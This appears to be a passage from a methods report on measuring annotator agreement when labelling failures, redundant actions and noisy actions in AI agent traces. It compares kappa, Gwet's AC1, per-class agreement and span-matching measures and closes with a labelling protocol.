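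Coding agents that work through a command line leave traces much like an intrusion agent's. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,794 such traces, 1,184 of them from failed runs. Two annotators labelled each failed run with the cause of the decisive error, the step where it happened, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. They also recorded what the agent did once it could no longer recover. In 15% of failed runs, the agent mostly kept repeating the same approach, and those runs accounted for 29% of the steps wasted after recovery was no longer possible.

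Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. It was 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for the three steps, using a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses. The study has no separate figure for the repetition category.

These values are high partly because both annotators started from the same draft. Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and each annotator then reviewed the trace and corrected the draft. The annotators worked independently of each other, but if both accepted the same wrong label from the draft, it would still count as agreement.

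*LongRCA Bench* (2026) gives some indication of how well annotators agree without a draft. Its 22 annotators, all computer science students, also had to find the step that caused a failure. They had a model-written summary of the trace that did not suggest a cause. Where two annotators labelled the same trace, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and came within five steps in 50.3%. In 38.1%, they were more than 20 steps apart.

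The two studies used different traces, definitions and statistics, so the draft can't explain the whole gap. Even so, it would be unwise to expect a kappa of 0.94 from annotators who start without a draft. The same caution applies to *AgentProcessBench* (2026), where two experts labelled every step taken by tool-using agents and reached a kappa of 0.767. They had model outputs as guidance but were told to verify each step themselves.

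### Finer categories and lower agreement

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly agreement can fall as categories get narrower. Its scheme classifies agent behavior at three levels: 10 broad actions such as planning or retrieval, 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories. The table gives Cohen's kappa for pairs and Fleiss' kappa for the three models.

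| Level | Two humans (90 quotes) | Three models (523 passages) | Human and one model (36 quotes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| 120 detailed categories | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

At the most detailed level, the models agreed with one another far more than the humans agreed with one another, and far more than any model agreed with a human. The samples differ, and the models' figure covers only passages that all three models picked out. Still, the gap is another reason not to use agreement among models to predict agreement among people.

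Agreement could drop similarly for redundant actions, since two annotators may agree that an action was redundant but disagree on whether it was a re-observation or an unnecessary search. The drop may be much smaller, though, because there are five categories rather than 120.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the same scheme in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* and got much worse agreement at the scheme's broadest level. They compared one human's labels with those of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 56 steps from eight traces. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.43 for individual actions and was 0.30 for all decisions pooled. The human labeled 13 steps as the agent using its memory, and the model labeled none.

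A weaker model may explain part of the difference from Gao and colleagues' 0.66 to 0.79. The task was also harder, since the human and the model each had to find the relevant passages before labelling them. Annotators who label single commands don't have to find them first, because the trace already separates them.

Written rules for borderline cases seem to improve agreement. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) describes a pilot in which kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, mostly because of borderline cases. The researchers then wrote rules for those cases. For example, annotators should label a repeated failed retry as poor self-regulation and a malformed command as poor execution. A second person then labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from the research literature without seeing the earlier labels or any model output. Kappa was between 0.61 and 0.79, depending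 on the label and the source.

Li and colleagues' study has the best design to copy of the studies here, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. They don't say who took part in the pilot or whether it used comparable records. Their annotators also received failures that someone had already picked out, whereas an annotator of noise has to find a few noisy actions among many ordinary ones.

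### Why a rare label lowers kappa

Suppose two annotators each review 200 actions. Both mark the same 4 as noisy, and each marks 6 others that the other person doesn't. They agree on 188 actions, or 94%. Each has marked 5% of the actions, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

If the same 12 disagreements occur when about half of the actions are noisy, chance agreement is only 0.5 and kappa is 0.88. The table adds a third case, in which the two annotators never label the same action as noisy.

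| | Rare label | Balanced label | Nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark the action as noisy | 4 | 94 | 0 |
| Only the first annotator does | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second annotator does | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Neither does | 184 | 94 | 188 |
| Raw agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on "noisy" | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
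| Agreement on "not noisy" | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The low kappa in the first column, sometimes described as a statistical quirk, reflects real disagreement about noise. Each annotator marked ten actions, and only four of the ten were the same. However, kappas from traces with very different amounts of noise aren't comparable.

One response is to rely on raw agreement. *TRACE* (2026), which studies how people and AI controllers coordinate and is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' system of the same name, does this because 98.1% of its reviewers' verdicts fell into one category. Its raw agreement was 90% to 100%. However, reviewers who assigned verdicts at random in those proportions would agree about 96% of the time, so the raw figure is very weak evidence of reliability.

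**AC1.** The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to stay stable when one label dominates. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes-or-no label, the estimate is

Pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average share of items that the two annotators marked. In the first column q is 0.05, so Pₑ is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.93. AC1 avoids kappa's sudden drop, but it is even higher in the third column, where the annotators have no noisy action in common. An evaluator who reported only AC1 could present that result as near-perfect agreement.

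**Per-class agreement.** This measure looks at one label at a time:

agreement on "noisy" = 2 × both / (2 × both + only first + only second)

This measure is calculated the same way as F1, but without treating either annotator as correct. In the first column it is 8 / 20, or 0.40. It doesn't correct for chance, but it shows how often one annotator calls an action noisy when the other does, which is what readers are most likely to want to know.

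Badave and colleagues' published counts show that the choice of statistic can reverse a conclusion. Raw agreement between their judge and human reviewers was slightly higher on logical errors (89.8%) than on agents exceeding their role (88.9%). Logical errors were much rarer, and their kappa was only 0.21, compared with 0.66 for exceeding a role. AC1 reverses the order again, at 0.88 for logical errors and 0.84 for exceeding a role. Kappa's ranking is more trustworthy here because per-class agreement is also lower for logical errors (0.26) than for exceeding a role (0.73).

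The effect also appears when reviewers only accept or reject drafted labels. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers checked 500 diagrams of how faults spread through a software system. They agreed on 97.4%, with a kappa of 0.59. The acceptance rates imply that both reviewers rejected 10 diagrams and only one rejected another 13, so their agreement on rejections was 0.61.

Kappa is also sensitive to single actions when annotators mark few of them as noisy. If the annotators in the first column had agreed on one more noisy action, while still marking ten each, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.47. An evaluator needs many more than ten noisy actions for a difference of 0.1 in kappa to be meaningful.

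### Where an error loop starts and ends

Annotators can agree that an agent got stuck and still mark different steps. In the earlier 20-action trace, the password loop is steps 6 to 8, but an annotator who starts counting at the first failure will mark steps 5 to 8.

If only identical stretches count, these two people disagree completely. Span matching also accepts partial overlap. It divides the number of actions in both stretches by the number in either, here 3/4, and counts a match if the result reaches a threshold. These stretches match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8, so evaluators have to report the threshold with the result. They can then calculate per-class agreement with loops as the items.

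This method can give a low score when one annotator splits a loop that the other marks as a single loop. Suppose one annotator marks a loop of 30 actions. The other decides that the agent made a proper attempt at a fix on the 17th action, and marks a loop of 16 actions and another of 13. They agree on 29 of the 30 actions. At a threshold of 0.5, the loop of 16 matches the loop of 30, but the loop of 13 has no match, so agreement on loops is only 2/3.

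Krippendorff's unitising alpha handles boundaries without a threshold. It treats the trace as a continuous line on which annotators mark off sections, and compares their disagreement with what random placement would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the original version, two overlapping sections add to the disagreement the squared distance between their starts and the squared distance between their ends. A section that only one annotator marked adds its squared length. Starting the password loop one step early adds 1, while missing a ten-action loop adds 100. This suits an evaluator who cares most about long loops, but a few very long ones can dominate the result. The measure is also harder to explain than a count of matched loops, so it makes sense to report both.

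### Actions in the same run are not independent

If an agent retries a download 40 times with a slightly longer timeout each time, two annotators may disagree about whether a longer timeout could plausibly fix the problem. That one difference of interpretation can produce up to 40 disagreements in their labels. The usual formulas for the uncertainty of kappa treat these disagreements as independent, so the margin of error comes out too small.

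The formula for effective votes on a panel of judges also gives a rough estimate of how much correlation within traces reduces the effective sample size. The small study proposed earlier would have 30 traces of about 40 actions, or 1,200 actions. If the correlation between actions in the same trace were only 0.1, each trace would count as 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 8 independent actions, and the whole set as about 245.

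Resampling by run gives a more honest margin of error:

1. Draw 30 traces at random from the 30, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate kappa from all the actions in the drawn traces.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Gao and colleagues resampled whole traces 10,000 times when they compared successful and failed coding runs. Li and colleagues resampled whole GitHub repositories and papers, because one bug report often contained several failures. Neither used the method for annotator agreement, but the same reasoning applies because runs of the same task also resemble one another. Three tasks are too few to resample, so it is better to show the agreement for each task separately.

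### A labelling protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for labelling redundant and noisy actions:

1. **Write down the borderline cases first.** Each needs an example and a decision. The list should cover at least a scan repeated from a new machine, a new password tried on a locked account, a credential that the agent found and then lost, a change that might have fixed a failure, and several commands in one call.
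2. **Practise on traces that won't count.** Annotators label a few, discuss every disagreement and add the missing cases to the rules. The rules then stay fixed.
3. **Withhold model drafts.** Annotators may see neutral aids, such as a list of earlier commands with their results, but no suggested labels. If the budget requires drafts, annotators should label a random share of the traces without them, so that readers can see how much the drafts raise agreement.
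4. **Label independently.** Two people go through every action, including those that no program has flagged. They record redundancy and noise separately, and name the quieter alternative whenever they call an action noisy.
5. **Allow "can't tell".** In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that fix visual software, many disagreements concerned whether something hadn't happened or the trace simply didn't show it. A separate answer keeps missing evidence from turning into a "no".
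6. **Calculate agreement before any discussion.** The four counts for each label should be public, along with kappa and per-class agreement. The five types of redundant action each need their own figures, as do the boundaries of error loops. Margins of error should come from resampling by run.
7. **Reconcile afterwards and keep the first labels.** A third person can decide cases that discussion doesn't settle. When the *CUA-SWE* researchers reviewed 110 differing answers, they changed only 17 of the main annotator's labels, so the reconciled set would have told readers little about how often the two people had differed.

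A low agreement figure at step 6 doesn't have to end the study. If annotators agree well on redundancy but poorly on its five types, the evaluator can still publish the overall redundancy rate and leave out the breakdown. If they agree poorly on noise, the evaluator can tell from the quieter alternatives they named whether they interpreted the rule differently or one of them didn't know of a quieter command.
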